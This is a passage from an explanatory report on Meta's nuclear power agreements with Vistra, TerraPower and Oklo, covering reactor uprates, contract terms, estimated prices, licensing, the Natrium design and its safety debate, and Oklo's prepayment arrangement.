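| Perry, Ohio | 1,268 MW | 1,268 MW | 213 MW | 2046 |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | 908 MW | 908 MW | 80 MW | 2037 |
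| Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania (two reactors) | 1,872 MW | None | 140 MW | 2036 (Unit 1), 2047 (Unit 2) |
| Total | 4,048 MW | 2,176 MW | 433 MW | |

Meta is buying 54% of the power that Vistra's three plants can produce today. It is not buying any of the existing output of Beaver Valley, the largest of the three. Reports that Meta is buying power from three Vistra plants are correct, but they can make the purchase sound larger than it is.

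Vistra is still looking for customers for the rest. In February 2026 Burke told investors that the company could contract up to another 3.2 GW at Beaver Valley and Comanche Peak, its nuclear plant in Texas, World Nuclear News reported. In November Doré said Vistra was still talking to customers about its existing nuclear and gas plants (Ryder 2026, *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

The uprates are the less certain part of the purchase. In the filing's risk section, Vistra warned that completing them on the agreed terms and schedule was subject to "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances". A long enough delay might therefore allow one of the companies to withdraw from that part of the deal. Vistra did not explain who holds the termination rights or what would trigger them.

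### Whether deliveries have begun

Vistra said in its filing that deliveries would begin in late 2026 and cover all the existing output by the end of 2027. Burke gave more exact dates of December 2026 for Perry and December 2027 for Davis-Besse.

Vistra still appeared to be on schedule in November 2026, when it published its financial forecast for 2027. Ryder reported that the forecast includes income from the Meta contract for Perry's operating capacity. Ryder did not mention any such income from Davis-Besse, which makes sense because a contract that starts in December 2027 would add at most a month's revenue that year. But the forecast does not show that deliveries have started, and neither company had announced their start by 5 December 2026.

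Only the payments will change, so the plant will run as before. The first firm evidence will probably come in Vistra's fourth-quarter results, which it published in late February this year. At the average American capacity factor of 91%, Perry would supply Meta with about 10.1 TWh in 2027.

The uprates come much later. Burke said Perry's would be ready in 2031, with the other three reactors following one a year through 2034. Perry's uprate is nearly half of the 433 MW, so a delay there would matter more than a delay at any other reactor.

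### How an uprate works

A reactor's license limits how much heat it may produce, and most uprates raise that limit. The heat comes from splitting uranium atoms and turns water into steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. About a third of the heat becomes electricity, so the extra 213 MW of electricity planned for Perry would require roughly 640 MW of additional heat if the plant's efficiency stayed the same.

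The extra heat comes from the fuel. A plant replaces part of its fuel at each refueling. For an uprate, it loads more fresh fuel than usual or uses uranium enriched to a higher level, which contains a larger share of the atoms that split easily. Newsroom America's *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* (2026) describes both methods.

More heat makes more steam, so the pumps must push more water into the system, which may require larger motors. More steam also flows through the turbine, so the owner often replaces some of its blades and casings. The generator and the transformers that connect the plant to the grid must carry more power. The reactor vessel stays in place, and much of the cost of a large uprate is in this other equipment.

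Perry has a boiling water reactor, which sends steam directly to the turbine. Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley have pressurized water reactors, in which hot water from the reactor flows through large heat exchangers called steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam generators must therefore also be able to transfer the extra heat.

An owner can also gain some output without extra heat by installing a more efficient turbine. Vistra did not say how much of the 433 MW would come from better equipment and how much from running the reactors at higher thermal power.

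Before a reactor can exceed its old heat limit, the NRC has to amend its license. Its staff examine whether the fuel would stay within its temperature limits and whether the emergency systems could cool a hotter core, which keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. They also examine how faster flows would affect pipes and internal parts. After a 2002 uprate at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, stronger vibration cracked a steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam, and the owner had to shut down the reactor for repairs.

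The NRC distinguishes "stretch" uprates of up to about 7%, which usually need few major equipment changes, from "extended" uprates of up to 20%, which need many. Vistra plans to raise electrical output by 17% at Perry, 9% at Davis-Besse and 7% at Beaver Valley. The increase at Perry is large, but in 2002 the NRC approved a 20% uprate for the same type of General Electric reactor at Clinton, the Illinois plant whose output Meta buys from Constellation.

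Owners do most of the heavy work for an uprate while the reactor is shut down for refueling, which happens every 18 to 24 months. If a new turbine part arrives too late for one of these shutdowns, the owner must either wait for the next one or stop a profitable plant to install it. A factory delay of a few months can therefore postpone an uprate by a year or two.

The NRC approved more than 80 uprates between 2001 and 2010 but only 33 in the following decade, according to Newsroom America, because electricity demand had leveled off and cheap gas made the investment less attractive. Vistra expects its uprates to take about nine years and create around 3,000 jobs in engineering, construction and planned outages.

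### The $4.2 billion federal loan

Vistra expected to spend money on the uprates from 2026 to 2034, but less than 20% of it before the end of 2028. The company therefore has time to change its plans before it spends most of the money.

On 5 October 2026 the Department of Energy announced a conditional commitment to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion, much of what it needs for uprates and modernization at the three plants. The department's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) says the projects would add 433 MW, the same amount Meta has agreed to buy, and preserve nearly 4 GW of existing capacity. The offer also includes an option to finance possible uprates at Comanche Peak.

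**The loan had not closed when the DOE made this announcement.** A conditional commitment shows that the department intends to lend, but Vistra must meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the two sides sign the final documents and the department releases any money. The DOE did not list these conditions in detail. Newsroom America overstated the loan's status by writing that the DOE had "awarded" it. Neither side had announced a closing by 5 December 2026.

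It is tempting to divide the loan by the new capacity to find out what the uprates cost:

$4,200,000,000 ÷ 433,000 kW ≈ $9,700 per kilowatt.

This would be very expensive for an improvement to an existing plant, but the loan also covers modernization, including work to keep the reactors running for 20 years beyond their current licenses. An owner might replace aging pumps or control systems for that purpose even if the plant's output stayed the same. Vistra said in its January filing that its planned spending on the uprates included some life-extension work it had expected to do anyway.

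Vistra's 433 MW of uprates would cost about $1.9 billion, less than half of the maximum loan, if they cost as much per kilowatt as those planned by another company, Constellation. Constellation expects to spend more than $4.3 billion on nearly 1 GW of uprates, whose output Google will buy, or somewhat over $4,300 per kilowatt. Uprate costs vary widely from plant to plant, however, and the loan may not cover the whole cost of Vistra's projects.

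Vistra was already planning the uprates before the DOE offered the loan. It had signed with Meta nine months earlier and told investors then that it expected the uprates to meet its target of "mid-teens" percentage returns. Cheaper borrowing would make the uprates more profitable and perhaps more likely to go ahead on time. World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026) noted that Vistra was likely to focus on the uprates only after 2028.

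### What Meta may be paying

Neither company has disclosed the price. Energy Connects reported that Jefferies analysts estimated Meta might be paying at least $100 per MWh, but that figure combines all three January deals. Power from new reactors should cost more than power from old ones, so the price for Perry and Davis-Besse alone could be lower.

The same article quotes a range of $141 to $220 per MWh for nuclear power from Rob Barnett, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, compared with about $50 to $60 for gas, wind or solar. Barnett's range matches a 2025 estimate by the investment bank Lazard for newly built nuclear plants, so it is a poor guide to the price of power from Perry and Davis-Besse, which are decades old.

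Microsoft's contract for the reactor that Constellation is restarting at Three Mile Island may be a closer comparison. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that Morgan Stanley estimated its price at $98 per MWh and Jefferies at up to $115. That price has to cover the cost of the restart, whereas Perry and Davis-Besse were already running when Vistra signed with Meta.

Vistra's own forecasts allow a rough check on these estimates. The company told investors that once it was delivering everything in the contracts, the uprates would add 5% to 7% to its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, interest and routine investment. That increase is measured against its 2026 free cash flow forecast of $3.925 billion to $4.725 billion (Vistra, 2026). At the forecast's midpoint, the gain is $216 million to $303 million a year. Vistra also said that about 80% of the additional earnings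 would become free cash flow, so those earnings would be about $270 million to $378 million a year.

At a capacity factor of 91%, the 433 MW would make about 3.45 million MWh a year. That gives

$270 million ÷ 3.45 million MWh ≈ $78 per MWh

at the low end and

$378 million ÷ 3.45 million MWh ≈ $110 per MWh

at the high end. All of this electricity will be new, so nearly all the revenue from it counts as a gain for Vistra, and the main extra operating cost is a few dollars per MWh for fuel. Meta's price for the uprate power is therefore probably a little above these figures, in the range of $80 to $115.

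For the existing output, the same calculation gives only the increase over what the plants would otherwise earn, not the full price. Vistra expected this part of the contracts to add 8% to 10% to its free cash flow, or about $25 to $31 per MWh. If the plants would otherwise have earned $55 per MWh from selling energy and capacity, for example, Meta is paying $80 to $86.

These figures are approximate because the 80% is an average for both parts of the contracts and the result depends on a forecast for a single year. They suggest that $100 per MWh is a plausible price for the uprates and perhaps a high one for the existing output. Even at $80, Meta would pay almost $1.4 billion a year for the electricity from Perry and Davis-Besse. Its net cost would be much smaller, because it would either resell the power at the market price or buy that much less elsewhere.

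The price per MWh in these contracts also covers more than energy. Meta is buying the plants' capacity, which Vistra could otherwise sell in PJM's auctions, and Vistra describes the power as carbon-free. Comparing $80 or $100 with the wholesale price of energy alone would therefore overstate the premium Meta is paying.

### House Bill 6 and the threat of closure

In March 2018 FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned the three plants, announced that it would close all of them by 2021. It filed for bankruptcy three days later. The company, a subsidiary of the Ohio utility group FirstEnergy, sold its electricity in a market where prices had fallen. Drilling companies were producing large amounts of cheap gas in Ohio and Pennsylvania, which let gas plants set lower power prices, and demand for electricity had stopped growing. Perry and Davis-Besse were especially exposed because each has only one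 reactor, whose revenue had to cover the cost of a full staff of operators, engineers and guards.

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. FirstEnergy replaced the lid, but the plant was idle for two years. Because Davis-Besse has only one reactor, a serious fault can shut down the whole plant for a long time, and Meta may now share that risk.

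FirstEnergy Solutions wanted state help, and in July 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6. The law promised the two Ohio plants, Perry and Davis-Besse, about $150 million a year from 2021 to 2027, funded by a charge on electricity customers. It also supported two coal plants and weakened the state's rules on renewable energy and efficiency. The company then canceled its plans to close the two nuclear plants.

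A year later federal agents arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. Prosecutors showed that FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had channeled about $60 million to a nonprofit group that Householder secretly controlled. He had used the money to become speaker, pass the law and defeat a campaign to put it to a public vote. FirstEnergy admitted its part in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in March 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

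Perry and Davis-Besse stayed open even though they never received the subsidy. Ohio courts blocked the nuclear charge just before customers were due to start paying it in January 2021, and the legislature repealed that part of the law in March.

The threat of closure may still have been real. Gas and electricity prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, which nobody could have counted on in 2019. In August 2022 Congress also created a tax credit for existing reactors, worth up to $15 per MWh when power prices are low. The credit runs from 2024 through 2032 and gives the plants some of the protection that House Bill 6 had promised, at federal taxpayers' expense.

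By then the plants belonged to Energy Harbor, the company that had emerged from the bankruptcy. Vistra announced in March 2023 that it would buy Energy Harbor and completed the purchase about a year later, according to Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026). The NRC approved the transfer of the four reactors' licenses in September 2023, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*. Vistra chose to buy the plants almost three years before it signed with Meta, when it had no such contract.

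So Doré's remark that the plants were "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020 is somewhat misleading about what Meta changed. It fits Beaver Valley best, because the owner did not cancel that plant's closure until March 2020. The owner had already canceled the closures of the two Ohio plants in 2019. None of the three seemed close to shutting in January 2026, and the market has since become more favorable to them. According to Ryder, Burke said in November 2026 that prices for future power deliveries in PJM had risen.

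### Licenses, and what the contracts may change

American reactors start with a 40-year license, and all four of Vistra's have received one 20-year renewal. The NRC approved the most recent, for Perry, in July 2025, Nuclear News reported. Without it, the plant's license would have expired in 2026, the year Meta's purchases were due to start. Energy Harbor had applied for the renewal in 2023, so Meta's deal did not prompt it.

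A second renewal would extend the licenses to 2056 for Beaver Valley Unit 1, 2057 for Davis-Besse, 2066 for Perry and 2067 for Beaver Valley Unit 2. Each reactor would be about 80 years old when its license expired. In January 2026 Vistra announced only that it would begin planning to apply for these renewals. The NRC would have to examine whether the company can manage the aging of parts that are difficult or impossible to replace, such as the reactor vessel and the concrete around it.

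**Davis-Besse's contract lasts longer than its license.** If Meta starts buying the plant's output in December 2027 and continues for 20 years, the contract will end in December 2047, but the license expires in 2037. Vistra will need a second renewal to deliver roughly the last ten years. Perry's license and its part of the contract both end in late 2046.

The uprate at Beaver Valley Unit 1 depends even more on a license renewal, because Vistra plans to finish all the uprates by 2034 and Unit 1's license expires in 2036. Few owners would pay for a new turbine and years of engineering to sell the extra electricity for such a short time.

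Meta's contracts could make the most difference in these later years. The federal tax credit ends after 2032, and without a contract, an owner deciding whether to spend heavily on an old reactor would have to guess at power prices in the 2040s. The plants' history shows how badly such a guess can turn out. A guaranteed buyer removes much of that risk at Perry and Davis-Besse. At Beaver Valley, Meta's commitment covers only the additional 140 MW, so Vistra still has to find a buyer for the existing output or accept the market price.

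Vistra has several years left to apply to renew the licenses. Under the NRC's usual rule, an owner that files a sufficient application at least five years before a license expires may keep running the reactor while the agency decides. To qualify, Vistra would have to file by early 2031 for Beaver Valley Unit 1 and by spring 2032 for Davis-Besse.

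## What has Meta agreed with TerraPower, and how does a Natrium plant work?

Meta's agreement with TerraPower is mainly about preparing to build, because TerraPower, unlike Vistra, has no running plants to sell electricity from yet. The agreement covers up to eight Natrium units with a steady output of 2.8 GW, the largest share of the 6.6 GW. TerraPower's only plant under construction, in Kemmerer, Wyoming, will serve other customers, but its progress matters to Meta because Meta's units would follow the same design.

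### Two units, and rights to six more

The two parts of the agreement differ a great deal in how firm they are.

| Part of the agreement | Steady output | Target date | What Meta has agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two units | 690 MW | As early as 2032 | To fund early development |
| Up to six more units | 2,070 MW | By 2035 | To hold rights to the energy |
| Total | 2,760 MW | | |

Three quarters of the capacity is therefore in units that Meta has a right to use but, as far as the companies have said, no duty to pay for. According to GeekWire, all eight units should be operating by 2035 if TerraPower builds them all.

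Even for the first two plants, Meta has promised less than the headlines suggested. Early development of a reactor usually means choosing a site, studying the ground and preparing a license application. TerraPower also mentioned funding "to support the deployment" of the plants, a looser phrase that could include later payments. But neither company has said that Meta must pay for construction or buy the electricity at an agreed price.

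In January the companies hoped to identify a site for the first pair "in the coming months". Andrew Richards, TerraPower's vice president of government affairs, told GeekWire they were looking all over the country. TerraPower (2026) mentioned the Meta agreement again in August but gave no location, and neither company appears to have named one since. The American Nuclear Society noted that TerraPower signed preliminary agreements in 2025 to explore sites in Utah and Kansas, but TerraPower has not linked either state to Meta. Both states are outside PJM, so a plant in either would not supply the grid that serves Prometheus.

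The lack of a site makes 2032 harder to reach, because an application for a construction permit has to cover the local geology, water and environment. TerraPower received its permit for Kemmerer more than four years after choosing the site. A second application should go faster, since the NRC has already reviewed the design. But TerraPower is allowing about four years for construction at Kemmerer, and at that pace it would need a permit for Meta's first units by 2028.

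In August, TerraPower chose the South Korean company Hyundai Engineering & Construction to build up to eight future Natrium reactors, with guarantees on price, completion and performance. TerraPower did not say that these were Meta's eight. A contractor that guarantees a price normally bears at least part of any overrun, which would leave less of that risk to TerraPower and Meta. For now this is a framework agreement, and the companies have not published the guarantees.

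### From fast neutrons to steam

When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases heat and a few neutrons, which can split other atoms and keep the reaction going. The neutrons start out very fast. In an ordinary reactor they bounce off the hydrogen in the cooling water and slow down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. Natrium is a fast reactor, which means it doesn't slow the neutrons down. Each neutron is then less likely to split an atom, so Natrium needs fuel enriched to contain more uranium-235. This fuel, called HALEU, is still hard to buy.

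Natrium is a fast reactor, so it uses sodium as its coolant instead of water, which would slow the neutrons. Sodium is a metal that melts at 98°C, carries heat very well and slows neutrons much less than water does. It boils at about 883°C, and according to TerraPower's *Frequently Asked Questions* the reactor runs more than 350°C below that. The coolant therefore stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure. A pressurized water reactor must keep its water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure to stop it from boiling.

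The heat passes through several stages on its way to the turbine, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* on the Kemmerer permit describes:

1. The reactor core sits in a pool of liquid sodium and heats it.
2. Heat exchangers inside the pool pass the heat to a second, separate loop of sodium. Neutrons make the sodium in the pool radioactive, and this arrangement keeps it inside the reactor vessel.
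3. The second loop heats molten salt in another set of heat exchangers.
4. The salt flows to a different part of the site, the "energy island", and collects in tanks.
5. Hot salt from the tanks boils water, and the steam drives a turbine and generator.

The reactor produces 840 MW of heat, and the plant turns 41% of that into 345 MW of electricity. Water-cooled reactors convert only about a third of their heat because their steam is cooler. The *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that advises the NRC, gives an output of 336 MW for Kemmerer. This lower figure may exclude electricity that the plant itself uses.

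Earlier sodium-cooled reactors usually had only a thin metal wall between the sodium and water in their steam generators, and the two react violently if the wall leaks. In Natrium, the salt separates them. The NRC accepted that a fault on the energy island should not affect the reactor's safety. TerraPower's Chris Levesque said that roughly two-thirds of the plant therefore came under Wyoming's oversight instead of the NRC's, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*.

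### What the heat store adds

The salt tanks let the turbine's output vary while the reactor produces heat at a constant rate. When demand is low, the turbine uses less hot salt than the reactor supplies, and the rest builds up in the tanks. When demand peaks, the turbine uses the stored salt as well as what the reactor is supplying.

TerraPower says a unit can raise its output from 345 MW to 500 MW for over five hours. The extra energy for five hours is

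(500 MW − 345 MW) × 5 hours = 775 MWh.

This is a minimum. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) puts the duration at more than five and a half hours, which would make the total about 850 MWh.

All of this energy has to come from the reactor at some other time. Suppose a unit runs at 500 MW for five hours and spreads the recharging over the other 19 hours of the day. It then has to hold back an average of 775 ÷ 19 ≈ 41 MW, so it delivers about 304 MW in those hours. The day's total is

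(500 MW × 5 hours) + (304.2 MW × 19 hours) ≈ 8,280 MWh,

exactly what a steady 345 MW would deliver in 24 hours. In practice it would be slightly less, since the tanks and pipes lose some heat.

Over a year, a unit would make about 2.75 TWh with or without the store, assuming the American average capacity factor of 91%, which may be high for a new design. Using 500 MW in that calculation would give nearly 4 TWh, which is 45% too much. TerraPower's announcement says storage could raise the output of all eight units to 4 GW. Meta used the steady 2.8 GW in its 6.6 GW total, which is the right figure to compare with its other nuclear deals.

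Storage still lets the plant sell more electricity when prices are high and less when solar farms have pushed them down, and the extra 155 MW helps the grid when power is scarcest. Storage is less useful to a data center, which draws power day and night. If Meta took a constant 345 MW from each unit, no heat would be left over to store. The companies have not said who would decide when to fill and empty the tanks.

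### The first plant, at Kemmerer

Kemmerer is a town of about 2,400 people in southwestern Wyoming, next to a coal-fired power station that is due to stop burning coal. TerraPower chose the town in November 2021 as the site for its new plant. The plant will supply the area served by the utility PacifiCorp, so its output is not part of Meta's 2.8 GW.

The DOE selected Natrium in October 2020 for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which pays half the project's cost, up to $2 billion. The money funds design, licensing and fuel development, as well as facilities for making fuel and testing sodium equipment, according to the DOE's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026).

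Estimates of the total cost differ widely. Meadows (2026), in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, calls it a $4 billion project. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group that has long criticized the nuclear industry, gives a figure of $10 billion in its statement *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025). The two figures may not cover the same things, since TerraPower's own budget includes design work and a fuel factory that later plants would not have to pay for again. The federal government would cover half of a $4 billion total but only a fifth of a $10 billion one. TerraPower had raised more than $1.6 billion from private investors by January 2026, judging by the funding rounds GeekWire listed.

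The project is behind its original schedule. The DOE first wanted the reactor running within seven years, by 2027. TerraPower then aimed for 2028, but in December 2022 it announced a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier of its fuel was in Russia, which had invaded Ukraine. The company now gives 2030 as the completion date. Its subsidiary told the NRC it expected to finish construction by 28 February 2031, and Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, reported an in-service date of 2031. These dates are compatible if construction ends in late 2030 and the reactor starts supplying customers the next year, but 2031 is the safer date to use.

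**TerraPower is applying separately for a permit to build the plant and a license to run it.** It applied for the construction permit in March 2024. The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted unanimously to approve the permit on 4 March 2026, and the staff issued it on 9 March, according to the agency's *NRC Issues Construction Permit to US SFR Owner*. Construction of the nuclear plant began in April, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). Since June 2024 TerraPower had been working only on non-nuclear buildings, including a facility for testing sodium equipment and a training center.

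The DOE called this the first permit the NRC had issued for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, while the NRC described it as the first in more than 50 years. Both can be right, because the NRC dates from 1975 and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the older permits.

The commissioners stressed that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower had not asked the NRC to approve any particular safety feature, and the staff approved none. The company expects to apply for the operating license in 2028 and will then have to defend the finished design in detail. This route lets the company start building before the design is complete, at the risk that the NRC will later object to something already built.

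### The dispute over safety

Some of Natrium's advantages come from its low pressure. If a pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water flashes into steam, which can carry radioactive material out with great force. Natrium's sodium coolant stays far below its boiling point, so no comparable force would drive it out of a broken pipe.

Natrium also has two systems that can remove the core's remaining heat after a shutdown by letting sodium and air circulate naturally as they warm and cool. The advisory committee found that the design does not depend on electricity or operators to shut down safely. It still wanted proof that the natural circulation would work as calculated, and that the long air passages would stay open after events such as a severe storm.

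This kind of design has some experimental support. GeekWire noted that TerraPower is building on technology from an experimental reactor in Idaho that ran for nearly 30 years. In 1986, operators of that reactor, EBR-II, cut power to its main coolant pumps with the automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor's heat output fell on its own, and the fuel was undamaged. But EBR-II produced less than a tenth as much heat as Natrium will, and a larger core may not behave the same way.

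Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the design has "major safety flaws" compared with existing reactors. His statement came out in December 2025, a day after the NRC announced that its staff had finished their safety review. The commissioners did not mention him in their order three months later, but they addressed several of the same issues.

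**Sodium fires.** Hot sodium burns in air and reacts with water and concrete. In 1995 a sodium leak at the Monju reactor in Japan started a fire that released no radioactive material but kept the plant shut for more than 14 years. The NRC's staff listed sodium fires among the main uncertainties at Kemmerer, including during the transfer of used fuel from sodium to water. When the commissioners asked whether existing fire standards were good enough, the staff and TerraPower replied that they were good enough for a construction permit. The staff will examine the final fire protection design before the plant can run.

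TerraPower's main protection against leaks is the layout. The reactor vessel has no openings below its lid, and a second vessel around it would catch a leak. TerraPower says this eliminates the possibility of losing the coolant, but that applies only to the sodium pool. The second sodium loop runs through pipes, as did the sodium that leaked at Monju. The company also plans to try out its equipment in the sodium test facility before the reactor starts. Jeff Navin, its director of external affairs, said the purpose was "making sure that it's acting in the way we anticipate it will", according to Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer Nuclear Plant Clears Key Regulatory Hurdle A Month Early* (2025).

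The salt creates a new hazard because it can react with sodium. The advisory committee called the heat exchangers between the two innovative but "one of the least mature elements of the plant". TerraPower intends to design them so that a leak could mix only negligible amounts of salt and sodium, but it still has research to do on this. A proposed permit condition would require the company to report on that research every year.

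**Sudden rises in power.** Lyman also warned of "inherent instabilities" that could make the reactor's power climb quickly and damage the fuel. In a water-cooled reactor, water that boils away stops slowing neutrons, so the reaction weakens. A fast reactor lacks this safeguard. If sodium boiled in the middle of a large core, or if the fuel moved closer together, the reaction could speed up. Other effects slow the reaction, such as the expansion of a hot core, which lets more neutrons escape.

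The advisory committee concluded that rising temperatures in Natrium reduce power overall. It was less satisfied with the evidence for the size of the safety margin, and asked for the uncertainties to be worked out before the operating license. Designers of earlier sodium reactors also considered an accident in which the fuel shifts into a more reactive arrangement and releases a burst of energy. TerraPower intends to show that such an accident is too unlikely to need planning for, partly because its metal fuel makes a burst improbable even after the fuel melts. The committee will review that argument later.

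Most American reactors stand inside a containment building, a nearly leak-tight shell of steel and concrete that can withstand the pressure of escaping steam. Natrium will instead have a "functional containment", a series of barriers that together have to keep radioactive releases within legal limits. It is the first commercial power reactor to use this approach, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026).

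The plant has physical barriers with limits on how much they may leak, so Lyman slightly overstates the problem when he says it has no physical containment. But he is right that the barriers are weaker in some respects. The committee found that the design allows more leakage than earlier sodium reactors did, and that TerraPower does not class some parts of the outer barriers as safety equipment. It still expected the overall risk to be lower because of improvements elsewhere in the plant, and thought TerraPower could reasonably be expected to justify the approach once the design was complete. The NRC's staff had not reached a final view on whether the containment was adequate.

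These two complaints are behind Lyman's nickname for the plant, "Cowboy Chernobyl". The Chernobyl reactor was prone to power surges and lacked a full containment building. Unlike Chernobyl, Natrium runs at low pressure and tends to lose power as it heats up, so the comparison is misleading about how likely such an accident is. But it does explain why the quality of the barriers would matter a great deal if TerraPower's calculations were wrong.

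The NRC had planned to finish its review in August 2026, and the staff completed their part about nine months early. Lyman blamed political pressure, including an order from President Trump that set an 18-month limit. The NRC attributed the speed to a small core team, more use of audits and shorter documents. Levesque credited years of meetings with the NRC before TerraPower filed its 14,000-page application. He told Power Magazine that a company focused on safety shouldn't have to worry about hurrying the regulator.

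The speed alone does not show that the staff were careless, because a construction permit normally leaves detailed questions for later, even without White House pressure. Lyman's stronger argument is that adding a containment building once construction has begun is "utterly impractical". If the NRC found the barriers inadequate in 2029 or 2030, it would therefore have to refuse a license to a nearly finished plant or accept a lesser fix. TerraPower legally bears that risk, because the permit does not entitle it to an operating license. But the NRC would not find it easy to refuse a project with up to $2 billion of public money in it.

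### Bechtel's departure and the schedule

Bechtel, one of the largest American engineering companies and TerraPower's construction partner since 2020, withdrew from building the Kemmerer reactor in September 2026. The news came out through a notice to the state of Virginia about job reductions affecting some 200 employees at Bechtel's Reston headquarters. *Bechtel splits with Bill Gates-backed nuclear project, files layoff notice* (Thibault, 2026) reported the notice on 18 September. Bechtel said it expected to move these employees to other nuclear projects without layoffs.

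The two companies gave few reasons for separating. Bechtel told World Nuclear News (*Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026) that it had been working under an early phase of the contract, which preceded the full job of engineering, buying equipment and building. As they considered the next phase, the companies "decided to move forward separately". According to Meadows, they had failed to agree on terms, but neither company has said whether they disagreed about the price, the schedule or who would pay for overruns.

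Bechtel is staying to finish the sodium test facility. TerraPower said it would rebid the main contract and that subcontractors already on site would keep construction on its current schedule. By mid-October, the company had not named a replacement. Hyundai Engineering & Construction would be an obvious candidate, since TerraPower had chosen it for later reactors five weeks before the split became public, but that agreement does not cover Kemmerer.

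TerraPower has not announced any delay, and in October Meadows still gave a completion date of around 2030, but this is only weak evidence that the plant will be finished on time. Work on the site was at an early stage in September, and subcontractors can continue excavation and foundations for a while without a lead contractor. Before the harder work begins, the new lead contractor will have to study the design, hire people and settle the price, on which Bechtel and TerraPower could not agree.

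The split has already disrupted plans for housing workers. The project will bring more than 1,600 of them to the Kemmerer area at its peak, and Bechtel was considering about seven proposals for temporary accommodation when it left. The mayor, Robert Bowen, told Meadows that "we can't have workers come with nowhere to live". The city has extended one bidder's option on more than 70 acres until 8 December 2026.

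The supply of equipment looks more secure. TerraPower has arranged for companies from Spain, South Korea and Canada to make the reactor's largest parts. HD Hyundai will make the reactor vessel, and Doosan Enerbility will make the guard vessel around it and the core barrel, which surrounds the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium components* (2026). TerraPower picked these suppliers in December 2024, but Doosan signed its manufacturing contract only in August 2026, after more than a year of adapting the design so its factory could make the parts. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (2026) reported 12 further awards soon afterward and said TerraPower had secured all the items that take longest to make.

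A delay at Kemmerer would matter to Meta mainly because TerraPower hopes to learn from its mistakes there, which should make a second plant cheaper and quicker to build. But to deliver Meta's first units in 2032, TerraPower would have to start building them around 2028, at least two years before Kemmerer is due to produce electricity. By then it could apply what it had learned about foundations and suppliers, but not what it would learn from running the reactor.

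## What has Meta agreed with Oklo in Pike County?

Unlike TerraPower, Oklo has a site for Meta's reactors. In December 2025 it bought 206 acres in Pike County, in southern Ohio, next to a former uranium enrichment plant. On 5 January 2026 Oklo and Meta signed an agreement that lets Meta pay in advance for electricity from a campus of up to 1.2 GW on this land. But two months later Oklo told investors that it had no binding contract to sell power to anyone.

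### From two small reactors to sixteen larger ones

The Department of Energy used to own the land. Oklo bought it with help from the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), a nonprofit that redevelops the area around the old plant. Oklo had agreed with SODI in 2023 to build two 15 MW reactors there, according to the American Nuclear Society. The current plan is for 40 times that capacity.

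In a July 2026 fact sheet, Oklo (2026) gave 75 MW as the size of the reactors for Ohio. The full campus would therefore need

1,200 MW ÷ 75 MW = 16 reactors.

Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive and co-founder, said on a March earnings call that the first phase would be 150 MW around 2030 (Oklo, 2026). That is two reactors, or one-eighth of the campus. At the average American capacity factor of 91%, they would generate about 1.2 TWh a year, roughly a fifth of what a 1 GW cluster like Prometheus might use. Oklo would then have to finish the other 14 reactors by 2034.

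### How the prepayment works

A customer that prepays gives the developer some of the money it needs before its plant runs, and gets it back later as electricity, usually through a credit on its bills or a lower price.

Suppose Meta paid $100 million in 2026 and the contract added 8% a year to its credit. (These figures are invented, since the companies have not published the real ones.) By 2030 the credit would be worth

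$100 million × 1.08⁴ ≈ $136 million.

One 75 MW reactor would generate about 0.6 TWh a year, worth $60 million at $100 per MWh, so the credit would cover a little more than two years of the reactor's output.

This resembles a loan that Oklo repays in electricity. If the reactor is late, Meta waits longer to be repaid, and if it never runs, Meta depends on any refund rights it negotiated. Oklo has said little about these terms. The recent developments in Oklo's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed in March, include three sentences on the agreement, which give no amount, deadline or refund conditions.

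Oklo's January announcement (2026) left room for spending the money on site studies or engineering as well as fuel, but the company mentioned only fuel in its annual report.

Meta had probably not paid Oklo a very large sum by the end of September 2026. Oklo's cash and securities rose from $3.0 billion to $3.13 billion in the third quarter, and *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Faces A $6.3 Billion Funding Gap* (Scott, 2026) attributed the whole increase to sales of new shares. A payment of several hundred million dollars in those months would have been hard to miss. Meta may have paid more in November, when Oklo signed the fuel contracts with Centrus that Meta's prepayment supports. The fuel is enough for up to five reactors, and Oklo plans to use some of it outside Ohio, so Meta's money may be helping Oklo order more fuel than the first phase needs.

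### A customer without a power contract

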